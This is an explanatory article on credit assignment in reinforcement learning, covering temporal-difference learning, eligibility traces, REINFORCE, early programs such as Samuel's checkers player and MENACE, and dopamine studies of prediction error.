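# Credit assignment: how learning systems link delayed, sparse and partly observed outcomes to their own actions

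## What it means to assign credit for an outcome

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action, or each part of a learning system, contributed to an outcome. When a chess program wins after forty moves, some of its moves helped, some hurt and many made no difference, but the result does not show which were which. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the name to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

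Credit assignment is mainly a problem in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system uses a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, to learn which actions to take. It gets harder as more actions come before the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. If the only feedback is whether the task succeeded, the agent gets a single reward for all those turns and tokens.

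### A task with two choices

Suppose a learner makes two choices in a row, each between left and right. After the second choice, it gets a reward of 1 if its first choice was left and 0 if it was right. The second choice doesn't affect the reward. At the start, the learner doesn't know how its choices determine the reward.

Its *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. Say the policy begins as a coin toss, so that $\pi(\text{left} \mid s) = 0.5$ everywhere. A *trajectory* is one complete run of states, actions and rewards:

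$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1)$$

Here $r_0$ is always 0 and $r_1$ is the final reward. Of the four possible trajectories, left-left and left-right earn 1, and right-left and right-right earn 0.

The *return* is the total reward from a given moment $t$ to the last step $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when measured from the first choice and 1 when measured from the second. A learner that credited each action with the return that followed it would therefore slightly favour the useless second choice over the first, which produced the reward. The rest of the example assumes $\gamma = 1$, so delay does not reduce a reward's value.

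The *value function* is the return to expect from a state under the current policy, and the *action value* is the return to expect after a particular action there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The starting state has value 0.5, since half of all runs succeed. After a left the value is 1, and after a right it is 0. The *advantage* is the difference between the two quantities, or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

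$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Going left first has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and going right first has an advantage of $-0.5$. Both second choices have an advantage of 0.

Anyone who knows the rules can work out these numbers, but the learner has only its runs to go on. After a single run of left, right, reward 1, it has as much reason to credit the second choice as the first. More runs will distinguish their effects only if the policy varies the two choices independently. A policy that always repeated its first choice would produce only left-left and right-right, so the learner could never tell from those runs which of the two lefts earned the reward.

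*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same task to show that a learner can act optimally without having learned which of its actions mattered. In this task, any policy that goes left first is optimal, whatever it does next.

### Delay, sparsity and partial observation

*Delay* means that the result comes late. Someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe feels the effect of each turn of the tap twenty seconds later, after they have already turned it again. Many learning methods handle delay by treating closeness in time as a sign of cause. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that when the decisive action lies far back, these methods strengthen whatever the learner happened to be doing just before the reward arrived.

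*Sparsity* means that most steps bring no signal. A three-digit combination lock opens immediately on the right number, so there is no delay, but 999 of the 1,000 numbers do nothing. Researchers often conflate delay and sparsity. The survey distinguishes them by measuring how much knowing the action changes the distribution of returns one should expect. In the two-choice task, under the coin-toss policy, the first choice completely determines the return, providing one bit of information, and the second adds none. For someone dialling the lock at random, each try provides about a hundredth of a bit on average.

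Sparsity also raises the problem of exploration, the search for experience worth learning from. A system cannot assign credit for opening a lock that has never opened. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, exploration has to produce some successful runs, and once there are enough of them, a failure to learn from them is a failure of credit assignment. They leave open how few successes a good method should need.

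*Partial observation* means that either the judge or the learner does not see what determined the result. A homeowner who inspects a new roof from the pavement before paying sees only the tiles, so the roofer is paid the same even if the lining underneath is torn. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) works through a case in which two different situations look alike to the learner. Suppose that after its first choice the learner cannot tell whether it went left or right. The state in between then has a single value, 0.5, averaged over both histories. A learner that grades its first choice by the predicted value of the next state, as temporal-difference methods do, will rate left and right equally, however much it practices. Waiting for the actual reward corrects this, but in a longer and noisier task that reward also reflects every chance event along the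 way.

### Feedback that corrects and feedback that grades

A teacher who saw the learner go right could tell it to go left, but a reward of 0 doesn't identify the correct action. Barto, who has worked on reinforcement learning since the late 1970s, regards this as what separates it from supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. Computing an error in supervised learning requires knowing both what the system did and what it should have done, whereas a reward is an evaluation, and whoever gives it need not know the right action. Barto compares this to a film critic, who can dislike a film without having a concrete idea of a better one. The critic could even judge the film by its effect on other people, without having seen it.

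The main attraction of reward is that people can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced or described. But a reward gives the learner less information than a correction. With two options, a reward of 0 is nearly as informative as a correction, because only one alternative remains, but with a thousand options it rules out only one. A reward of 0.7 leaves open whether some untried action would have earned 0.9, so the learner has to try other actions to find out.

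Researchers confused the two kinds of feedback for a long time. Barto quotes Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, who in 1960 described their error-correcting network as working by "trial and error". Barto thinks the study of real trial-and-error learning languished partly because people believed they were already doing it.

### Credit over time and credit within the learner

Credit can be assigned to parts of the learner as well as to its actions. When a neural network chooses an action, the choice depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, some of which made that action more likely and others less likely. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* therefore splits the problem in two. Temporal credit assignment means working out which action in a sequence deserves the credit, and structural credit assignment means working out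 which component inside the learner does.

The structural question has a very good answer when someone can supply an error at the output. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe it for networks with *hidden units*, which sit between input and output and whose correct states nobody specifies. In a forward pass, each unit $j$ adds up the outputs $y_i$ of the units below it, weighted by the connections, $x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i$, and passes the sum through a smooth curve to get its output $y_j$. The procedure then compares the network's final outputs with the desired ones, $d_j$, to get an error $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (y_j - d_j)^2$. A backward pass uses the chain rule to find how much $E$ would change if each quantity in the network changed slightly. A single weight's share of the credit for the error is $\partial E/\partial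 w_{ji} = (\partial E/\partial x_j)\, y_i$. A hidden unit's share is the sum over all the units it feeds, $\partial E/\partial y_i = \sum_j (\partial E/\partial x_j)\, w_{ji}$, which lets the calculation continue to the layer below. Finally, the procedure changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces $E$. The weight on a connection from a unit whose output was zero does not change, because that connection contributed nothing to this error.

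The method trains hidden units to represent useful features. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it completed the other four correctly. Some of its hidden units encoded a person's generation or branch of the family, although the data didn't label either one.

Backpropagation, though, needs the desired output $d_j$, which a reward does not include. A reward of 0 at the end of the two-choice task does not show which choice failed or what the network should have done instead. Some other procedure must first turn the final reward into a number for each action. Backpropagation can then propagate that number back to the weights.

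### Why credit has no agreed definition

It is less clear what that number should measure. Pignatelli and colleagues find that half a dozen informal statements of the problem from research papers agree, but the formulas differ. Their survey compares ten of these formulas, treating each as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of the action's influence. It defines the credit assignment problem as learning from experience whichever function the designer has picked. This is a tidy way to compare methods, but it doesn't settle which function to pick, as they acknowledge.

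The two-choice task is enough to make the formulas disagree. Take the run left, right, reward 1.

The *expected value*, $Q$ above, is 1 for both choices. The second choice scores as high as the first only because a win was already certain when the learner made it. The advantage corrects for this by subtracting the value of the state before each choice, which leaves 0.5 for the first choice and 0 for the second.

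*Influence on the outcome* starts from what happened and looks back. Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the policy's probability of an action with $h(a \mid s, z)$, the probability that the learner took that action given that the return turned out to be $z$. The action's contribution is the fraction

$$c = 1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}$$

of the return. Every run that earned 1 began with a left, so for the first choice $h = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. Knowing the return does not change the odds on the second choice, so there $c = 0$.

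The *causal contribution* of a choice is how much lower the reward would be if the run were replayed with that choice swapped and everything else held fixed. Here the first choice contributes 1, because swapping it lowers the reward from 1 to 0, and the second contributes nothing, because swapping it leaves the reward unchanged.

| Measure of credit | First choice, policy goes left half the time | First choice, policy goes left nine times in ten | Second choice, either policy |
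|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hindsight fraction of the return | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Effect of swapping the choice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the policy learns to go left, the advantage of going left shrinks towards zero, although that choice still determines the result just as much. This is correct for improving the policy, because little remains to gain, but badly misleading as an explanation of why the run succeeded. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) supports measures that shrink in this way. The properties it lists as desirable include giving less credit to actions the policy would probably have taken anyway, giving none to actions with no causal effect, and making the credits add up to the return, measured against a baseline. Action values lack the last two properties here, assigning 2 units of credit for a reward of 1.

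Credits calculated by swapping one choice at a time may not add up to the total reward. If the rules changed so that at least one left earned a reward of 1, swapping either choice in the run left-left would leave the reward unchanged. Each choice would therefore get zero credit, even though they produced the reward together. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, would give each choice half the credit.

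Chance also makes credit harder to assign. If a coin toss added 1 to the reward on half of all runs, a single high return would be poor evidence of a good choice. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as "separating skill from luck". Its method accounts for later events, such as the toss, that affect the reward but carry no information about the learner's action, so in effect it compares runs that had the same luck.

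Pignatelli and colleagues see a trade-off between action values and causal knowledge. Action values are easier to learn because they need only a statistical association between actions and returns, and they are enough for picking better actions, but they become less reliable when the environment changes. Causal knowledge holds up better under such changes and can carry over to new goals, but it is notoriously hard to infer from recorded experience.

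It is sometimes impossible to assign credit from a log alone. Zhang gives a proof that can be restated as follows. An agent sees a coin toss that its log omits. It goes left on heads and right on tails, and it always succeeds. In one possible world, left always works and right works only on tails. In another, right always works and left works only on heads. Both worlds generate the same log, half lefts and half rights, every one a success. But choosing left over right, regardless of the coin, raises the average reward by a half in the first world and lowers it by a half in the second. A longer log would not help. Learning even whether left deserves credit or blame would require restoring the original situation, including the coin's result, and trying the other action.

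## Learning from prediction errors, 1959 to 1997

A learner can start learning before a result arrives, because its prediction of the result usually changes along the way. If a chess player thinks a position is even but sees two moves later that she is losing, she has learned something about the earlier position before the game ends. *Prediction-error learning* changes a prediction in proportion to the difference between it and either what later happened or what the learner later predicted.

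### Samuel's checkers program

The idea of learning from prediction errors dates from the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer after eight or ten hours of play.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead at least three moves and sometimes as many as twenty. It scored each board it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. It then worked backwards to the current position, assuming that it would always pick the best move for itself and that its opponent would pick the move worst for the program. This backed-up score is usually a better estimate of the current position's value than the weighted sum applied directly, because it accounts for some of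 the play that follows.

At each turn, Samuel's program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the backed-up score of the current one, which was the better judgement. He called the difference *delta*. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so features that had raised it deserved more weight and features that had lowered it deserved less. A negative delta suggested the opposite. The program set the weights from a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, instead of applying these changes directly. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and regularly replaced the ones that correlated worst.

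Samuel soon ran into the credit assignment problem, and wrote of the "misassignment of credit". The program ignored any delta below a minimum size, so that small fluctuations would not disturb the weights. But quiet preparatory moves produce small deltas while captures produce large ones, so the position just before a spectacular capture got credit that belonged to the positions that had made it possible. As a remedy, he had the program compare positions further and further apart until delta passed the minimum, and then correct the score of the earliest position in that stretch. He admitted that this could push the credit too far back.

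The first version learned erratically. Over 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. After the repairs, the learning copy of the program won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 against a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game. Samuel judged the repaired program a better-than-average player, though after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

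Samuel's program moved each score towards a later score, but nothing tied the last score to who had won. The result of a game affected only whether the program kept its new weights. A program that gave every position the same score would always have had a delta of zero, and Samuel saw that his program might learn to count the squares on the board, which never change. He guarded against this by including a term for piece advantage that the program could not adjust. This term also set the program's goal. Samuel noted that if the term's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

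Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that the guard was incomplete because the adjustable terms could still cancel the fixed one. He thought this might explain why Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long stretches of self-play, and why setting its largest weight to zero got it improving again. Samuel believed that this change freed the program from a local peak. Sutton suggested instead that the scores had drifted towards a function that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning.

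### Correcting a prediction by its outcome

Engineers and psychologists, meanwhile, worked out how to correct a prediction when the outcome is available. The rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 applies to a prediction $P = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each $x_i$ is a measurement and each $w_i$ an adjustable weight. Once the outcome $z$ is known, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(z - P)\,x_i$$

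The learning rate $\alpha$, a small positive number, controls the size of the step. Suppose a forecaster uses three measurements, 1, 0 and 2, to predict rain with probability 0.5, and it rains, so $z = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights change by 0.05, 0 and 0.1. Backpropagation extends the same rule to networks with hidden units.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner arrived at almost the same formula in 1972, from experiments on animals. In classical conditioning, an animal meets a cue, such as a tone, followed by an outcome, such as food or a shock, and comes to respond to the cue. Rescorla had found that pairing the cue with the outcome isn't enough to produce this learning. If shocks come just as often without the tone as with it, animals don't learn to freeze at the tone.

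In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each cue $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, and after each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(R - \sum_{j\ \text{present}} V_j\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, $\alpha_i$ measures how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. All the cues share one error, calculated from their combined prediction. This explains Rescorla's result if the cage also counts as a cue. Suppose shocks come in 40% of all periods, with or without the tone. The cage is always there, so its strength rises to about 0.4. The cage alone then predicts the shock rate, so the average error during the tone is $0.4 - (0.4 + 0) = 0$ and the tone gains no strength.

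This model becomes the Widrow–Hoff rule if $x_i$ is 1 for each cue that is present and 0 for each that is absent, the strengths are the weights, and $z$ stands for $R$. The one remaining difference is that Rescorla and Wagner allow each cue its own learning rate and let that rate vary with the outcome.

Both rules assign credit well among things that are present together, but much less well when the outcome is several steps away. The Widrow–Hoff rule can still pair each earlier observation with the final outcome, but it has to store all the observations until that outcome arrives, and it ignores what happens in between. The Rescorla–Wagner model treats a trial as a single event with no order inside it. Suppose a light already predicts food perfectly, and a bell then comes before the light with no food afterwards. The combined prediction is 1 and the outcome is 0, so the model makes the bell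 a predictor of *no* food. Pavlov's dogs instead began, at first, to salivate at the new cue, because it predicted a cue that they already associated with food.

### Correcting a prediction by a later prediction

Sutton's paper supplied the theory that Samuel's program lacked. He gave the name *temporal-difference* (TD) learning to methods that adjust each prediction toward the next one. His example is a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises its predictions for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. A conventional method makes no change until Saturday, then raises or lowers them depending on whether it rained.

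The derivation starts from the Widrow–Hoff error. Take a run of predictions $P_1, P_2, \ldots, P_m$ followed by an outcome $z$, and write $P_{m+1}$ for $z$. The error of any prediction is the sum of all the later changes:

$$z - P_t = \sum_{k=t}^{m} (P_{k+1} - P_k)$$

If the forecast probabilities of rain from Monday to Friday are 0.5, 0.75, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and it then rains (counted as 1), Monday's error is 0.5. The changes from each forecast to the next, and from Friday's forecast to the outcome, are 0.25, −0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which also add up to 0.5. A learner can therefore correct Monday's forecast in daily steps.

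Substituting this sum into the Widrow–Hoff rule and regrouping the terms by day gives an update that the learner can apply at every step:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t} \nabla_w P_k$$

The gradient $\nabla_w P_k$ measures how much each weight affected prediction $k$. For a weighted sum, it is the list of measurements $x_k$, and for a neural network, backpropagation can calculate it. By the end of the run, the weights have changed by exactly as much as under the Widrow–Hoff rule, but the learner needs to keep only one running sum instead of every past observation. For runs of up to $M$ steps, Sutton estimates that this can reduce the required memory and peak computing speed to about $1/M$ of what the Widrow–Hoff rule needs.

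So far only the bookkeeping has changed. The learning itself changes when recent predictions get more of each correction than distant ones. Sutton multiplied the share of a prediction made $k$ steps ago by $\lambda^k$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta w_t = \alpha\,(P_{t+1} - P_t)\,e_t, \qquad e_t = \nabla_w P_t + \lambda\, e_{t-1}$$

The running sum $e_t$ is an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of which weights contributed to recent predictions and are therefore eligible for credit or blame. This family of methods is called TD($\lambda$). At $\lambda = 1$ the trace never fades and the result matches the Widrow–Hoff rule. At $\lambda = 0$ each change in prediction corrects only the prediction just before it.

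For a task with rewards along the way and a discount $\gamma$, the prediction becomes the value function $V$, and the TD error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

TD(0) adds $\alpha\,\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$. Updating one prediction towards another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping also explains the puzzle of the bell. When the light follows the bell, the prediction of food rises, and this positive error increases the bell's value before any food arrives.

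The TD error can also score each action separately, which a final reward does not do. If the value function is correct, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage. In the two-choice task, choosing left first produces an error of 0.5, and the second choice produces an error of 0. The actor-critic systems of the 1980s used such errors to train a policy.

If the weights change during a run, part of the difference between predictions made at different times may come from the weight update. Early versions of Samuel's program compared a saved score with one calculated from newer weights, and the scores oscillated, much as an electrical circuit does when its feedback arrives late. Samuel fixed this by recalculating the saved score after every correction. Sutton recommends the same precaution.

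### The random walk

Sutton tested the methods on a simple task whose correct answers are easy to calculate. Five states, A to E (he labelled them B to F), are arranged in a row. Every walk starts in the middle, at C, and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The reward is 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is the probability of leaving on the right, which is $\tfrac16, \tfrac26, \tfrac36, \tfrac46$ and $\tfrac56$ for A to E.

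Suppose every prediction starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first walk goes C, D, E and off the right end. The steps from C to D and from D to E produce no error, because all three predictions are the same. The last step produces an error of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The methods differ only in how they use that error.

TD(0) corrects only the prediction for E, by $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. A Monte Carlo method, which waits for the outcome and compares every prediction with it, raises the predictions for all three states by 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the traces at the final step are 1 for E, 0.9 for D and 0.81 for C, so their predictions rise by 0.05, 0.045 and 0.0405.

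| State | True value | Starting prediction | After TD(0) | After TD(0.9) | After waiting for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5405 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

TD(0) is slow to update the values of states far from the outcome. If the same walk happened again, D would move towards E's new value and reach 0.505. C would not change until the third walk, and then only to 0.5005. When the reward is hundreds of steps away, this delay is a serious handicap. One remedy is to store the run and process it from the end, so that E changes first, then D moves towards the new E, and C towards the new D. Sutton thought this should give the best predictions when the data already exist, but it gives up the advantage of learning during the run.

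The table also shows a drawback of waiting for the outcome. C's starting prediction was already correct, but because this walk happened to end on the right, the Monte Carlo update moved the prediction away from C's true value. Over many more walks, such errors would average out.

Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and compared seven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. For each value, he measured the root-mean-square error (the typical distance between the learned predictions and the true probabilities), averaged over the 100 sets.

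In one experiment Sutton presented each set of ten walks repeatedly until the weights stopped changing. The error was smallest at $\lambda = 0$ and largest at $\lambda = 1$, where the method is the Widrow–Hoff rule. In the other experiment he presented each set only once, starting from predictions of 0.5, and tried a range of learning rates. The Widrow–Hoff rule again did worst, even at its best learning rate. The best $\lambda$ was now about 0.3 rather than 0, because TD(0) had too few walks in which to pass information back from the ends.

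The result from repeated presentation is surprising because the Widrow–Hoff rule minimises the error on the training data. However, the outcomes of ten walks vary a good deal by chance, and a method that fits them as closely as possible also fits that chance variation. Sutton proved that TD(0), repeatedly shown the same data, instead converges to the predictions that would be right if the observed frequencies of moves between states were the true ones. Calculating those predictions directly would require statistics on every pair of states, whereas TD(0) stores only one number per state.

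The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the learner's measurements distinguish the states properly. Sutton also proved that, under similar conditions and with a small enough learning rate, TD(0) trained on fresh data converges on average to the true values. He left open whether the same held for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A small task built to suit these assumptions is weak evidence that bootstrapping helps with checkers or weather prediction, but it isolates why bootstrapping can help.

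### Bias and variance

A learned prediction can be a better training target than the actual outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game example. Long experience has shown that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, a player reaches a position never seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. A method that learns from final outcomes rates the new position as a winning one, because the player won the only game in which it occurred. TD(0) rates it about as bad as the position that followed. If the rest of the game depended only on the bad position, TD(0)'s rating is right because the win was luck.

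This is a trade between *variance*, which is how much a target varies from run to run, and *bias*, which is how far off it is on average. In the random walk, the final outcome from C is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. If the neighbouring predictions are correct, the one-step target is $\tfrac13$ or $\tfrac23$, with a variance of about 0.028, a ninth as much. But the neighbouring predictions are wrong at the start of learning, when the one-step target for D is always 0.5 while D's true value is 0.667. TD(0)'s target for D therefore has no variance but a bias of −0.167. The actual outcome is an unbiased target however wrong the predictions are.

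The parameter $\lambda$ sets a point between these extremes. As the course notes *Eligibility Traces* explain, TD($\lambda$) in effect aims at an average of many targets, which look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ each time. With $\lambda = 0.9$, C's target in the walk above puts a weight of 0.1 on D's prediction, 0.09 on E's, and the remaining 0.81 on the actual outcome:

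$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.905$$

Moving a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.905 gives 0.5405, the same figure that the trace produced.

More experience usually shrinks the bias because the later predictions improve, but not if the learner cannot observe what matters. Sutton gives an example in which the bad position usually loses but always wins when the new position came before it. In that case, the method that used the actual outcome was right and TD(0) was wrong. The single game described above is consistent both with this case and with the one in which TD(0) is right.

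Learning fails in the same way on the two-choice task when the learner cannot tell which first choice it made. Every prediction error then occurs at the reward, after the second choice, and TD(0) never uses it to update the first. An eligibility trace would apply part of each error to the first choice, which is a good reason to use a longer trace when the learner observes only part of the state.

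A trace still credits predictions by when they happened, not by whether one event caused another. John Holland's *bucket brigade* (1986), a method for systems made of many if-then rules, instead passed credit back along the chain of rules that had triggered one another. Rules bid for the right to act, and a winning rule passed the amount of its bid to the rules whose messages had triggered it. Sutton considered the two methods closely related and left open which way of assigning credit was better.

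### Dopamine

The best-known evidence on whether brains also learn by TD comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the TD error with recordings from monkeys. The neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The TD error is likewise positive when juice is unexpected, zero when predicted juice arrives, and negative when it fails to come.

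That match depends on what the animal believes about its situation. Starkweather and colleagues (2017) gave mice an odour followed by a reward after a variable delay. When the reward always came, the dopamine response to it was smaller after longer waits, but when a tenth of trials had no reward, the response was larger after longer waits. TD predicts this increase if the mice grew more convinced as they waited that no reward was coming.

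In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to find its cause, as some machine-learning methods do. In their model, ANCCR, an animal learns how often a cue preceded the reward, $p(c \mid r)$, and uses Bayes' rule to convert this into a forecast, $p(r \mid c) = p(c \mid r)\,p(r)/p(c)$. They ran eleven tests to distinguish ANCCR from prediction-error learning. In one, inexperienced mice received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine signalled prediction error, the response should have shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar there, but it grew.

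Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended TD. Their mice learned that an odour brought water 75% of the time. Adding unannounced water between trials reduced their licking and dopamine response to the odour. When a different odour announced the extra water, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell less. The original odour preceded the same fraction of rewards in both cases, so looking back from rewards to that odour alone does not explain the difference. TD can explain it if the model gives the waiting period its own value, because unannounced water then makes waiting more valuable and the odour less of an improvement. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies in defence of ANCCR that mice may treat two odours leading to the same water as partly equivalent,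 which would protect the original association.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the laboratory behind ANCCR, trained mice with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn with the short gap and 8.8 with the long one, so the total training time was about the same. ANCCR predicts this scaling and standard TD models do not, though the scaling did not hold at gaps of an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. A TD model with its learning rate scaled in the same way fitted the behaviour almost as well as ANCCR, but did not match the final level of the dopamine response. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a fixed learning rate per trial, but weaker evidence against prediction errors.

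## Learning from reward alone, and joining it to prediction, 1961 to 1995

Unlike a weather forecaster, a chess player has to choose moves as well as predict. One way to learn which moves to choose, without learning to predict, is to wait for the result, then repeat what came before a win and avoid what came before a loss. Marvin Minsky's 1954 dissertation had described a neural network that learned from reward, but he came to doubt that this approach could solve hard problems.

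In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) asked how to "assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions" in a game. He quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who thought it extremely doubtful that "win, lose, or draw" gave a machine enough information to learn anything in the time available. Minsky suggested that a learner facing a million decisions could give each one a millionth of the credit, but only if the decisions contributed more or less independently to the result. He thought machines whose decisions were that independent could solve only weak problems.

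Minsky's example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg, designed to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 random instructions, ran them on a simple problem such as combining two bits, and after each success made those instructions more likely to appear in the same places. It solved a few very simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as pure guessing would have. Minsky thought the credit belonged to groups of instructions that worked together, so rewarding each instruction separately could not succeed.

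Minsky proposed rewarding subgoals and training machines on problems of gradually increasing difficulty. He also sketched a device that would learn which signals usually came before a reward, and would then supply its own reward whenever they appeared. If such signals could also acquire value from one another, the device could reward long chains of steps. But this would create a positive feedback loop, and he warned that the machine's values might drift away from anything useful.

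### A learning machine made of matchboxes

A game of noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves, and crediting all of them works quite well. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described MENACE, a machine made of 287 matchboxes, one for each essentially different position that the opening player can face. Each box held beads whose colours stood for moves. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, then played the move shown by the colour of the first bead to reach the front.

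After the game, the operator made the same change to every box that had been used. A win added three beads of the colour played, a draw added one, and a loss removed the bead that had been drawn.

Although each move in a game gained or lost the same number of beads, the probabilities of later moves changed more. The opening box held four beads of each of three colours, so a win raised the chance of repeating the opening move from 33% (4 in 12) to 47% (7 in 15). The boxes for the machine's fourth move held one bead of each colour, so a loss removed the move permanently, and a win in a box with three colours raised its chance from 33% to 67%. Michie intended this because he thought a recent choice was more likely to be responsible for the result. That is often true in noughts and crosses, but the rule assigns too little blame to an early mistake that loses the game.

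Michie also had a computer simulate the machine, with both players learning. After a few hundred games they played at near-expert level. In two learning runs against an opponent that moved at random, the program never became infallible. Michie suspected that the rewards and punishments were so strong that it settled on moves from too little evidence. He then changed the program to score each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as good for a player that usually lost and bad for one that usually won.

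### Deriving REINFORCE

Michie chose his rule because it seemed sensible. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) derived a family of rules, which he called REINFORCE, that on average change a policy in a direction that increases expected reward.

Let the policy $\pi_w(a \mid s)$ depend on adjustable weights $w$, and let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The quantity to increase is the average return, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability:

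$$J(w) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

The gradient of $J$ gives the direction in which to change the weights. The learner cannot calculate this sum directly, because it does not know how the environment works. But the derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla \ln P = \nabla P / P$, turns the gradient into an average over runs, which the learner can estimate by acting:

$$\nabla_w J = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla_w \ln P_w(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\, \nabla_w \ln P_w(\tau)\,\big]$$

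The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $w$:

$$\nabla_w \ln P_w(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term on the right is the change in weights that would make one of the chosen actions more likely. The update after a single run is therefore

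$$\Delta w = \alpha\,\big(G(\tau) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $b$ is the *baseline*, a number subtracted from the return. The learner needs no model of the environment and no predictions, and for each weight it only has to keep a running sum until the reward arrives.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. In any state, the baseline's average contribution is

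$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)\,\big] = b \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_w \pi_w(a \mid s)}{\pi_w(a \mid s)} = b\,\nabla_w \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_w 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount. The baseline can depend on the state or on earlier rewards, but not on the action being evaluated.

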